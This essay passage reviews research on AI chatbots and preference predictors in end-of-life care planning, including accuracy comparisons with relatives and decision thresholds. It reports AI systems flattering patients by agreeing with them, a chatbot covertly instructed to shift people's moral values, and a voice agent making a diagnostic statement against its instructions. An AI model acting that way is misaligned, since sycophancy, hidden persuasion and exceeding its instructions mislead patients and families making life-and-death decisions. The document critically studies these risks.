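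Later researchers have mostly tried to choose better questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) was an early example. Tiwari and Jabarian (2026), in *GUIDE*, use conversation to learn how people want to invest their money, and report that after few questions their method gives better recommendations than earlier ones. *VISTA* (2026) selects the survey questions whose answers should most help to predict a person's later answers, and stops when the remaining questions would add little. This stopping rule would suit a tired patient. Selecting questions this way would also suit a family, because it favours questions that bear on decisions over those that only fill in a profile.

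Much of this newer evidence, including GUIDE's, comes from simulated people. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in well for human participants on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question. So a method that works on simulated investors may still fail with a real patient who is deciding how much disability to accept.

### Tests with patients and people planning ahead

Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, cite research in which only 37% of seriously ill older adults had a serious illness conversation with a doctor, on average 33 days before they died. Nearly three-quarters of older adults visit an emergency department in their last six months of life, but a doctor there spends about 16 minutes with each patient, and a conversation that follows a standard guide often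 takes more than 20.

Rahman and colleagues built ED GOAL-AI, a voice agent, to fill that gap. They fine-tuned a small language model on 500 invented conversations based on real transcripts, and ran it on the hospital's own equipment to keep patients' answers private. The agent asked patients five questions aloud through a tablet. The first was what a good day looked like for them, and the third was "Thinking about medical care in the future, what matters most to you?" The others covered their understanding of their illness, whether they had told the people closest to them what care they would accept, and what would matter most if time became short. The agent could ask for clarification up to twice per question, and the researchers instructed it not to discuss diagnosis, prognosis or treatment.

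Of 55 patients with an average age of 74, 49 completed the conversation, which took 4.5 minutes on average. Most found it acceptable, and 52 rated it completely respectful. Patients' average score for feeling heard and understood was 4.49 out of five for their doctors and 4.25 for the agent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few patients, that does not show that the two were equally good.

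Those scores don't reflect how serious the failures were. In one conversation, the agent made a diagnostic statement against its instructions, and in two others it got stuck repeating a question. Rahman and colleagues traced these faults to how the system stored the conversation history, and saw no more of them after fixing it. But only about 30 patients used the corrected version, so an error that affects one conversation in 50 could easily have gone unseen.

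The study measured whether patients could and would talk to the agent. It had no comparison group, and it did not check whether patients' answers captured what they valued or whether doctors later used those answers. If the father had told such an agent that a good day meant seeing his grandchildren, his son and daughter would have learned something, but they would still have had to decide how much dependence he would accept for more of those days.

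Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, come closer to a specific treatment decision. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 or over, most with experience of life-limiting illness in themselves or their families, "trained" ACPAgent, a system running on GPT-4o, to speak for them. They chose the activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. Then, for each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they said whether they would want CPR, an attempt to restart the heart if it stopped. After each answer, ACPAgent gave a recommendation with reasons, and they said whether it matched what they would want.

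Participants agreed with ACPAgent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But they answered after reading the agent's argument, and in nine of the 65 cases they had just chosen the opposite. Comparing the recommendations with participants' first choices is a fairer test of prediction, and gives 56 matches out of 75, or about 75%. Giving the more common answer in each scenario would have matched 53. The workshops therefore provide little evidence that ACPAgent had learned what set each person apart, though 15 people are too few to rule it out.

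ACPAgent disagreed with a participant's first choice 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant switched to the agent's answer. Sim and colleagues had not expected this, and concluded that the agent and the participants influenced each other. The agent's explanation may have reminded people of something they cared about but had overlooked. One participant said the agent "give me words that describe what I'm feeling". Or people may have given in to a fluent argument. The workshops do not show which happened, and a family reading the final record could not tell either.

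The exchange was also hardly a conversation, since participants filled in forms, read a block of text and could not question the agent's reasoning. Some of the most revealing remarks came from the group discussions that followed. One widow chose CPR in most scenarios even though she knew it was not very effective, because she wanted her children to feel that someone had tried. A program given only her tolerance for pain and cost would probably mistake those choices for a wish to live as long as possible.

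Longer exercises may help people to clarify their values. *Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)* reports a study of an interactive online tool that seriously ill hospital patients completed with a research assistant, typically in about half an hour. Nineteen of 25 said it helped them to think about and understand what was most important to them. This is their own impression, and the assistant's presence may have contributed. In the earlier trials, discussing a directive did not make surrogates more accurate, and the conversation that did improve agreement needed a trained guide. None of these prototypes has been tested, as in those trials, to see whether relatives know more about the patient's choices afterwards.

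### Whether people want to have this conversation with a machine

People may be less willing to talk to a chatbot about dying than to use one to fill in a form. *What Does a Chatbot Know About Life?* (2026) reports a survey of 203 adults with an average age of 64, of whom 75 had life-limiting illnesses and the rest considered themselves healthy. They were open to using chatbots for information and practical tasks in advance care planning, but strongly preferred people for more personal or emotional conversations. They wanted empathy and trust, and the paper's preprint reports that they felt chatbots currently lack both. They were more comfortable with a chatbot that was open about what it was doing, used text and worked alongside healthcare staff.

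These answers seem to conflict with the high ratings that emergency patients gave a voice agent, and with McFarland's evidence that patients tell AI systems personal things more willingly. But the emergency patients had agreed to take part, and they had just used the agent they were rating. People may also prefer a human listener and still admit more to a machine, because it will not look hurt. For example, a man who fears becoming a burden might not tell the daughter who would care for him.

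Some people would rather leave these decisions to their families, and a chatbot could talk to the families too. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned pilot study with relatives of nursing-home residents in Hong Kong. Wang, Chu and colleagues note that older adults in Chinese culture commonly delegate such decisions to their adult children. A sister project of the German trial *Project DECIDE II* is developing personalised chatbots for people aged 65 or over who are at risk of dementia, and for relatives of people who already have it. Those at risk are a good group to start with, because they can still answer for themselves and have a particular reason to do so soon.

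### How a chatbot can change the answer

Even if the father talked freely, the chatbot might influence his answers, most simply by asking leading questions. "Would you want to avoid being kept alive by machines?" invites a yes, and so does "Would you want the doctors to give you every chance of seeing your grandchildren?" A form with a box already ticked can change what patients choose, and a chatbot has many more opportunities to influence them because it words each question for the individual patient.

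Flattery is harder to notice. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. One ACPAgent participant complained that the agent was "very agreeable" and wanted it to be more critical, and another said it never said no. Suppose the father came home from visiting his friend and told a chatbot that he would rather be dead than live like that. An agreeable chatbot might reply that this made sense for someone who had always been so independent. A good nurse might ask what had upset him and learn that his friend had been left in wet clothes.

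Summaries can add things the person never said. If the father complained about being washed by a nurse, a chatbot might write, "You value dignity and independence more than a longer life." He never compared anything with a longer life, but he might approve the sentence because it is flattering and roughly in character. The summary could then influence his later answers. ACPAgent had a similar feedback loop, because each new prompt included whether the participant had agreed with the previous recommendation. If someone had agreed because they were persuaded by ACPAgent's reasons, that agreement became evidence for the next recommendation.

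A chatbot could also persuade people more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom chose their own topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

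Those AI systems were set up to change people's minds, which a care-planning chatbot should not be. But they did so mainly by giving information, which patients need to decide well. If a chatbot told the father that many people come to value life in a wheelchair, that could be a good reason for him to change his answer. If it gave him ten true facts about lonely nursing-home residents and none about contented ones, it would be steering him without saying anything false. Slower, shorter messages might weaken their persuasive effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this on medical choices.

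In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgement. For four other acts, they talked with a different chatbot about unrelated matters. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below.

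| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

Ratings of the other acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they probably did not notice the attempt to influence them.

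The design leaves some room for doubt. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings would not reveal this drift, because falling high ratings and rising low ones would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The participants were also much younger than most patients, and were judging strangers' behaviour.

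A chatbot without instructions to persuade may have much less effect. Li and colleagues compared people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph, and found that similar proportions of each group answered yes to each test question. That is reassuring, but the comparison would not detect a shift if the interviews pushed some people towards yes and equally many towards no. An agreeable chatbot might have this effect by strengthening whatever each person said first.

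### Checks on the record

Asking a question twice in different words can expose some of these problems. A chatbot could ask the father whether he would want doctors to keep him on the ventilator and, several questions later, whether he would want them to take him off it. If he said yes to both, his children would know that he tended to agree with whatever the chatbot asked, or that he had not understood. The two questions need to be far enough apart that he does not just try to match his first answer.

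Asking again after a few weeks can show whether an answer depended on a bad night or a recent visit. One ACPAgent participant said that her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, deeply and recently she had tested it. Repeated conversations would also keep the record up to date. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* notes that plans need regular review as health and values change. But the shifts that Teng and colleagues measured were still present two weeks later, so an answer that stays the same could have come from either the person or the first conversation.

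To detect that kind of influence, researchers need to know what people thought before talking to the chatbot, or to compare people who talked to different chatbots. They could repeat the ACPAgent exercise, randomly assigning participants to hear either reasons for CPR or equally good reasons against it, much like giving people drafts of directives that lean in opposite directions. An easier precaution is to have a second model, or a nurse, interview the same person without seeing the first record, and then discuss any differences with that person.

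The person should also correct the summary. This works best if each line links to the words it was based on. The father could then see that "values independence more than a longer life" came from a complaint about a nurse. Approval is weak evidence if people skim the summary. With participants' consent to such a test, researchers could add a false statement to some summaries and count how many people remove it. If a third of them missed it, families should give much less weight to a summary that a patient had only approved.

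### What talking leaves out

Even a perfectly neutral interviewer could not give the father experience of the life he was judging. One ACPAgent participant found the suffering in the scenarios "very hard to imagine" and wanted the agent to describe the symptoms and the odds. Otherwise, she said, she would ask for CPR on the assumption that she would return to normal. Other participants wanted forecasts that may be impossible to give, such as how much pain they personally would feel. A chatbot can report what other patients have felt and correct the assumption that CPR usually restores people to their old lives. It might also suggest that the father ask his friend whether the friend's days were as bad as they looked to a visitor. The father would then know more, but he would be relying on his friend's experience.

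Words alone can also leave out much of what a listener in the room would notice. When seriously ill patients became tearful, ED GOAL-AI sometimes replied "I completely understand", a phrase that doctors learn to avoid because they have not lived through the same thing. The system turned speech into text before passing it to the language model, so the model received the patient's words without the tears or the shaking voice. Weinstein and Gurel describe a long pause after one of them asked a friend what mattered most, and consider that pause one of the most important moments in medicine. ED GOAL-AI was designed to wait longer for older patients to speak, but a transcript would not show how long a patient had paused.

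Some newer models can process sound and video directly and might pick up a pause or a change of tone. They would still have to interpret it, and a pause can mean grief, confusion or a wish to talk about something else. When the father said that he would rather be dead, his son heard how he said it and saw his face. If the father had typed the same words to a chatbot that evening, his children would have an exact record of them but might not be able to tell whether he was expressing a settled wish or reacting to a terrible afternoon.

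## How accurate the machines are compared with relatives

Even a chatbot's careful record of the father's words would help his children only if someone could use it to work out the right choice about the ventilator. Researchers have begun to measure how often machines can do this. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, point out that no clinic had adopted a preference predictor 18 years after the first proposal, so the results so far come from surveys, imagined illnesses and invented patients.

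To judge a score of 70%, readers need to know how relatives scored on the same questions and how often the most common answer would be right if it were given for every patient. If 70% of patients want a treatment, a program that always answers yes will score 70% without using any information about them.

### Tests that included relatives

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used what a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a third also used richer information about the person's own preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the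 people and tested it on the remaining fifth.

All three models predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, and the best model scored 70.6%. This is a fairer comparison than comparing a machine's score with the 68% from older studies of relatives, because the models and partners were predicting the same people's wishes. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), a news item about the study from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes the models' performance slightly more cautiously, as equal to or better than that of relatives.

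Even the demographic model, which had no information about what any individual cared about, beat the partners. Unlike them, it had learned from everyone else's answers how common each reply was, and this may account for much of its success. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* covers 1,469 people aged 58 or over from the same Swiss survey, of whom 65.2% wanted resuscitation, so answering yes for everyone would be right about 65% of the time. The best model would get roughly five more people right in every hundred. The comparison is approximate because the two studies did not use identical samples and the 65.2% is weighted to represent the population. ACPAgent's score on CPR choices has a similar weakness.

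The Swiss answers also have Ana's problem, because only 9.3% of respondents correctly said that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. After adjustment for social and health differences, people who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. A model trained on these answers learns what people want when most of them misjudge the odds. Even if it correctly predicted that a man would accept resuscitation, his family would not know whether he would have accepted it had a doctor told him his chances.

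Resuscitation is also only one decision. The father might have wanted doctors to restart his heart but refused a third week on a ventilator. Ferrario and colleagues argue that predictors aren't used in clinics because they work out a few general preferences and apply them regardless of the setting or how quickly someone has to decide. They would rather design a predictor for a particular kind of case, such as severe brain injury in intensive care.

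The comparison by Starke and colleagues supports the claim that the model predicts better than unaided partners do. It does not establish their broader conclusion that such a predictor can improve surrogates' decisions, because partners shown the prediction might ignore it, or follow it only when they already agreed with it.

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues compared how well a language model and surrogates could predict patients' choices, using 12 pairs of patient and surrogate. The patients worked through dilemmas and explained their choices, and the model used those choices and explanations to predict what they would choose in new dilemmas. A dilemma might have been a choice between two more years with a carer washing the patient every day and a shorter life managing alone. The model was right 81.7% of the time and the surrogates 55.0%. With the model's help, the surrogates reached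 61.7%.

All three percentages fit a test of 60 choices, five for each patient, in which the model got 49 right, the surrogates without help 33, and the surrogates with help 37. If the 60 choices were unrelated, the usual margin of error would put the model's true accuracy between 70% and 89% and that of the surrogates without help between 42% and 67%. But five answers from one patient are related, so the real uncertainty is greater, and two or three unusual families could have changed the result considerably. The model's lead of 16 choices over the surrogates without help is still large enough to take seriously, and it is the most encouraging result so far for personalised prediction.

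The patients' choices and explanations also seem to have raised the model's accuracy, by 15 points compared with using only their ratings of their values. That would put its accuracy from ratings alone at about 67%, or nine fewer correct choices. This fits the argument that an observer can learn more from a choice and the reason for it than from a general statement of values. However, the practice and test dilemmas were the same kind of task, so a patient's answers may predict their choice in another dilemma better than what they would want in a real intensive care decision.

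The surrogates may have improved so little because they trusted their own judgment over the program's, as a daughter who thinks she knows her father has an obvious reason to do. Suppose that help had meant seeing the model's answer, and that surrogates who disagreed with it were as likely to adopt it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adopting it every time would have gained them 16 correct answers, so they would have gained four by adopting it about a quarter of the time. Some surrogates may also have answered according to what they thought best.

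This result weakens the hope that relatives advised by a machine would do better than either alone. To do better, surrogates would have to overrule the model mainly when it was wrong. In this test they made 12 fewer correct choices than the model, so overruling it lowered accuracy overall. Surrogates might use predictions better after practice or after seeing the patient's own explanations, but 12 pairs are too few to show what would help.

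### Invented patients

Other medical tests use synthetic patients, which avoids having to recruit real ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used real choices made by people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients. Each patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of living a long time, health limitations, and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

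The machine was right 70.5% of the time when every patient had the same 28 sample questions and 69.9% when the samples were random. With five sample answers it scored 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Ten answers raised this to 64%, and more answers brought little further improvement. It did better when the two treatments differed more clearly, but those are also the choices where a family would need the least help.

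These figures show that GPT-4 could pick up a pattern in a set of choices, but they are weak evidence that it could learn what sets one patient apart. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), by the same researchers, describes earlier results of about 70% as predictions of average choices from homogeneous data, so the synthetic cancer patients probably had much the same preferences. An earlier account of the cancer study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), also suggests this, because GPT-4's scores varied from patient to patient by about as much as luck alone would produce over 20 questions.

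That earlier account also put caregivers' typical accuracy at 50%, which made GPT-4 look 20 percentage points more accurate than a relative. The lead is about two points if relatives' accuracy is instead taken to be the usual estimate of 68%. The later article more cautiously calls GPT-4 comparable to surrogates.

For the follow-up, Cheng and colleagues created 605 synthetic patients who did differ from one another. Each chose six times between two donor kidneys, which varied in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how soon the transplant could happen. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices from some of the other five.

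| Earlier choices GPT-4 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One | 75.5% |
| Three | 78.2% |
| Five | 80.0% |

Four extra choices added 4.5 points to the score. The machine reached most of its score after a single choice, and much of that may come from preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. Testing it with no earlier choices would separate the effect of shared preferences from what it learned about the person.

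A statistical formula generated these choices from a few numbers per patient. Real patients misread questions, care about things the researchers left out and change how they decide halfway through. They may also decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues fitted small neural networks to people's kidney decisions, and the networks' accuracy fell from 82% to 76% when people had that option.

### Whether a model acts on the values it receives

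A hospital might skip prediction, tell a language model what the patient values and ask it what to do. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, tried this with 50 simulated patients who could not decide for themselves and faced an urgent choice. They wrote five value profiles for each patient, using numerical rankings, written questionnaires and short narratives. Three experts scored the models' recommendations out of five, giving an average of 3.92 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values.

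Short narratives produced the highest scores, which is encouraging for anyone who would rather have a patient's own words than a checklist. But a score of 3.58 for reflecting values is an expert's opinion of how well a recommendation fits a description, and it can't be converted into a percentage of correct choices because no real patient had made a choice. The models also misidentified the treatment under discussion in six of the 50 scenarios, a basic error that a doctor would have to catch.

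Experts who read one recommendation at a time cannot easily tell whether the model would have given the same advice to a patient with different values. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this by changing only the patient's stated values. He gave four models two cases based on real medical notes, one about cancer and one about the heart. Each case included one of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

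| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Every answer mentioned the patient's values, but those values changed the advice by only about an eighth to a quarter of the maximum possible. Before the patient had expressed any preference, the most and least aggressive models differed by 1.5 points. In these cases, the hospital's choice of model could affect the advice more than the patient's stated preferences did.

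Small shifts are not always mistakes. If someone has chest pain and needs a simple test, their views on long life should make little difference. Basu's study also has limits. It used only two cases, ran each once, and relied on ratings that the models gave themselves. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. But the result is a good reason not to accept a phrase like "given how much he values his independence" as evidence that this value affected the recommendation. Basu also tried instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning, but this didn't help, and its advice shifted slightly less. Making it score each option against those values worked somewhat better, though the gain could be due to chance.

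### What the 85% measured

The best-known evidence that machines can predict individuals comes from outside medicine. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 US adults about their life stories and their views on current issues, for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of opinions on politics, religion, family and institutions, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from their interview.

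In the 2024 version, the model matched about 69% of people's answers, and people matched about 81% of their own when they answered again. Advocates of personalised prediction cite a figure of 85%, which is 69 divided by 81.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, and added comparisons that make the figure easier to judge. People matched 79.5% of their own answers in this version.

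| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to the target questions | 75.2% | 95% |

A rule that ignores the person would score 75% on the adjusted scale, so 85% is much less impressive than it sounds. The raw figures are more useful, and they show that personal data helps. Accuracy was nine points higher with an interview than with demographic details, and more than 12 points higher with an interview plus survey answers. A family could reasonably want a gain of that size.

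The interview score hardly changed between the two versions, from about 69% with a 2024 model to 69.4% with a far more capable one. The comparison isn't exact, because participants' own consistency differed slightly between the versions, but it suggests that the content of a two-hour interview may now limit accuracy more than the model's ability to use it. If so, a better model will help the father less than asking him more questions would have.

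The last row of the table is relevant to the choice between population and personalised predictors. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. With demographic details alone, it reached 62.2%. Adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 75.2%, compared with 69.0% for the same model without the training. Other people's answers and the individual's own words each improved the predictions, so the two kinds of predictor may work best as one system. But a hospital could build it only for questions that many people had already answered. It might have enough answers about resuscitation but far fewer about spending a third week on a ventilator and then living in a nursing home and using a wheelchair.

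### When the questions are new

Personal data did not improve every prediction in that study. The participants also played games with real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. Predictions based on interviews and surveys were no closer to their choices than predictions based on demographic details. Both kinds tended to overestimate how rational people were and how much they cared about their earnings.

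A much broader test using *Twin-2K-500* (2025) found the same weakness. This public dataset contains more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people, on topics such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Researchers can put a person's answers in a prompt to create a "digital twin" of them. In first tests, the twins' accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

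In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and job applications. They asked each person's twin the same questions and compared the answers on 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
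| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy here includes partial credit for near misses. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 83%, which is why even random answers do well. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to the demographic details barely improved accuracy, and the difference could be chance.

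Correlation, unlike accuracy, measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins predicted people's relative positions perfectly, and 0 would mean their predictions gave no indication of who would answer higher. The full twins' correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 from demographic details, so personal data helped a little in telling people apart. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

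The results probably differ from those of Park and colleagues partly because the two studies differed in how closely the new questions resembled the old ones. Two hours of talk about family and faith reveal a lot about how someone will answer a survey on those subjects, even after researchers remove overlapping questions. Answers to personality tests reveal less about whether someone would share a particular news article. The studies also used different models and kinds of personal data, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributed.

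A treatment decision could resemble either case. If a predictor had an interview in which the father discussed illness, dependence and his friend's nursing home, its evidence would be fairly relevant to the ventilator question. With only ten years of emails about trains and grandchildren, it would have little relevant evidence and might offer little more than a guess about 81-year-old widowers, in language that sounded like his. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping people and making them too alike among the ways their twins distorted them.

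### The results side by side

This table omits Nolan's and Basu's studies of recommendations because neither measured how often a machine correctly predicted a person's choice.

| Study | People and task | Machine's accuracy | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss adults, resuscitation | Up to 70.6% | Partners scored lower; always answering yes, about 65% |
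| Thiha and colleagues | 12 patients, new treatment dilemmas | 81.7% | Surrogates, 55.0% alone and 61.7% with help |
| Cheng and colleagues | 50 synthetic patients, cancer treatment | 70.5% | 53% with only five sample answers |
| Cheng and colleagues | 605 synthetic patients, donor kidneys | 80.0% | 75.5% with one earlier choice |
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 US adults, social survey | 72.8% | Commonest answer, 59.3% |
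| *Twin-2K-500* | Over 2,000 US adults, repeated tasks | 71.7%, with credit for near misses | Own consistency, about 82% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 of the same adults, new studies | 74.8%, with credit for near misses | Demographic details only, 74.6% |

Ranking the machines by accuracy would be a mistake because the questions differed in how many answers people could choose from, how evenly people divided and how steady their answers were. The 72.8% on the social survey is arguably a better result than the 80.0% on donor kidneys, since most of the survey score's improvement over the simplest guess came from information about the individual.

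Only the Starke and Thiha studies compared the machine with relatives of the people it was predicting, and the machine was more accurate in both. The Swiss result is more reliable because the study was larger, but it mostly shows that statistics about other people can predict a person's answer to a single question better than their partner can. The direct evidence for the stronger claim, that a machine can learn an individual's values well enough to predict treatment choices far better than the family, is a test with 12 patients. The social survey results make that claim more plausible, while the digital twin results make it less plausible.

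None of these studies involved decisions about patients who were actually unconscious, but one project is moving in that direction. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that a researcher named Ahmad plans to test models on patient data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital, using injuries, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic details. The work was still conceptual when the article appeared. The eventual aim is to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives already do.

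## How accurate is accurate enough, and how anyone could check

If the father's children knew only that a machine was right two-thirds of the time, they would not know what kind of mistake it was likely to make. An accuracy score counts stopping a ventilator he wanted and continuing one he didn't want as one error each, but the first would probably kill him.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 70 would want doctors to try to restart their hearts and 30 would refuse. One program predicts that everyone wants resuscitation. Another uses information about each patient and correctly identifies 20 of the 30 who would refuse, but wrongly predicts that 20 of the other 70 would refuse too.

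| Program | Wanted resuscitation but predicted to refuse | Would refuse but predicted to want it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| Uses personal information | 20 | 10 | 70% |

The two programs have the same score, although the one that always answers yes has learned nothing about anyone. If doctors followed the better-informed program's predictions instead, they would spare 20 people an unwanted attempt at resuscitation and deny 20 others an attempt they wanted. That is no improvement even if the two mistakes are equally bad, and most people would probably say they are not.

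### When a likely refusal still means treating

A simple rule takes the difference between the mistakes into account. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would want treatment, *U* the harm of giving unwanted treatment, and *W* the harm of withholding wanted treatment. Then:

expected harm of treating = (1 − *p*) × *U*

expected harm of withholding = *p* × *W*

Treating does less expected harm when *p* × *W* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *U*, which rearranges to

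*p* > *U* ÷ (*U* + *W*)

If wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as giving unwanted treatment, doctors should continue treatment when the chance that the patient would want it is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Suppose a machine estimates a 30% chance that the father would want the ventilator. Continuing has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and stopping has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The doctors should therefore continue, even though the machine estimates a 70% chance that he would refuse.

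*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) gives a reason for weighting the mistakes unequally. A mistaken do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR, can irreversibly violate a patient's will, whereas doctors and relatives can still review a mistaken decision to treat.

But reviewing that decision does not always undo the harm. The father might recover enough to breathe on his own, leaving no ventilator to stop, and then live for years in a nursing home he would have badly wanted to avoid. If those years were as bad as wrongly ending his life, the threshold would be 50%, and the same 30% prediction would favour stopping the ventilator.

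Being able to change course later matters most when new evidence might turn up. Suppose that stopping the ventilator when the father would want treatment counts as 4 units of harm, as does keeping him alive for years against his wishes, while one extra week of unwanted ventilation counts as 0.5. If there is a 45% chance that he would want treatment, stopping now has an expected harm of 1.8 and continuing indefinitely has one of 2.2. If his children have a 50% chance of finding decisive evidence within a week, such as a letter, waiting a week lowers the expected harm to about 1.2. If they have nowhere left to look, waiting a week and then stopping has an expected harm of about 2.1, which is worse than stopping now. With these numbers, waiting a week is worthwhile if the chance of finding decisive evidence is above about 15%.

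### Who sets the weights

The ratio of 4 to 1 is a value judgement, and no test of a predictor's accuracy can supply it. Kohane leads the Human Values Project, which studies the values built into medical AI. In Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (2026), he describes one of the project's cases, in which a woman with severe anorexia kept refusing to eat. Doctors around the world split evenly over whether to feed her by tube against her will, and so did the AI models.

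American doctors gave more weight to patients' autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe did, and much more than the AI models did. Each model also leaned consistently in its own direction across dozens of cases. Kohane points out that an organisation typically picks one model instead of averaging many. A hospital could therefore adopt one model's way of weighing harms without anyone there having discussed it.

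Ahmad suggests building the weights into training, by penalising a model more heavily for wrongly recommending a DNR order than for wrongly recommending treatment. This would make the model more cautious, but its output would no longer be the patient's actual chance of wanting treatment. With standard methods and a penalty four times as large, the model would output 50% for a patient whose real chance was 20%. Relatives who took the 50% literally would be badly misled. If doctors then applied the 20% threshold to the output, they would count the extra harm twice and treat anyone whose real chance was above about 6%.

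It would be safer for the machine to report the ordinary probability and for people to apply the weights afterwards, where everyone can see them. The patient is the best person to set those weights. A year earlier, a nurse or a chatbot could have asked the father which mistake he would rather his doctors made if they could not work out what he wanted. He might have found this easier to answer than a question about ten days on a ventilator.

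### Whether a 30% chance means 30%

The threshold rule works only if the machine's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often patients want treatment. For example, among patients the machine gives a 30% chance of wanting treatment, about 30% should want it.

Ahmad imagines a system that reports a 90% probability that comfort care fits the patient's wishes. That leaves a 10% chance that the patient would want treatment, so doctors using the 20% threshold would withhold it. Suppose 100 patients get this output, but 30 of them would have wanted treatment. Withholding it from all 100 would cause a total harm of 30 × 4 = 120. If the machine had correctly reported a 30% chance that each patient would want treatment, the doctors would have treated all 100, and the harm would have been 70 × 1 = 70. The machine's accuracy is 70% either way, because it predicts refusal for the same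 100 people and is right about 70 of them.

A useful predictor has to be well calibrated and also distinguish between people. If 70% of people want resuscitation, a program that predicts a 70% chance for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction for the father uses no information about him. A more useful program might predict 95% for some people and 10% for others, with about 95% of the first group and 10% of the second actually wanting resuscitation.

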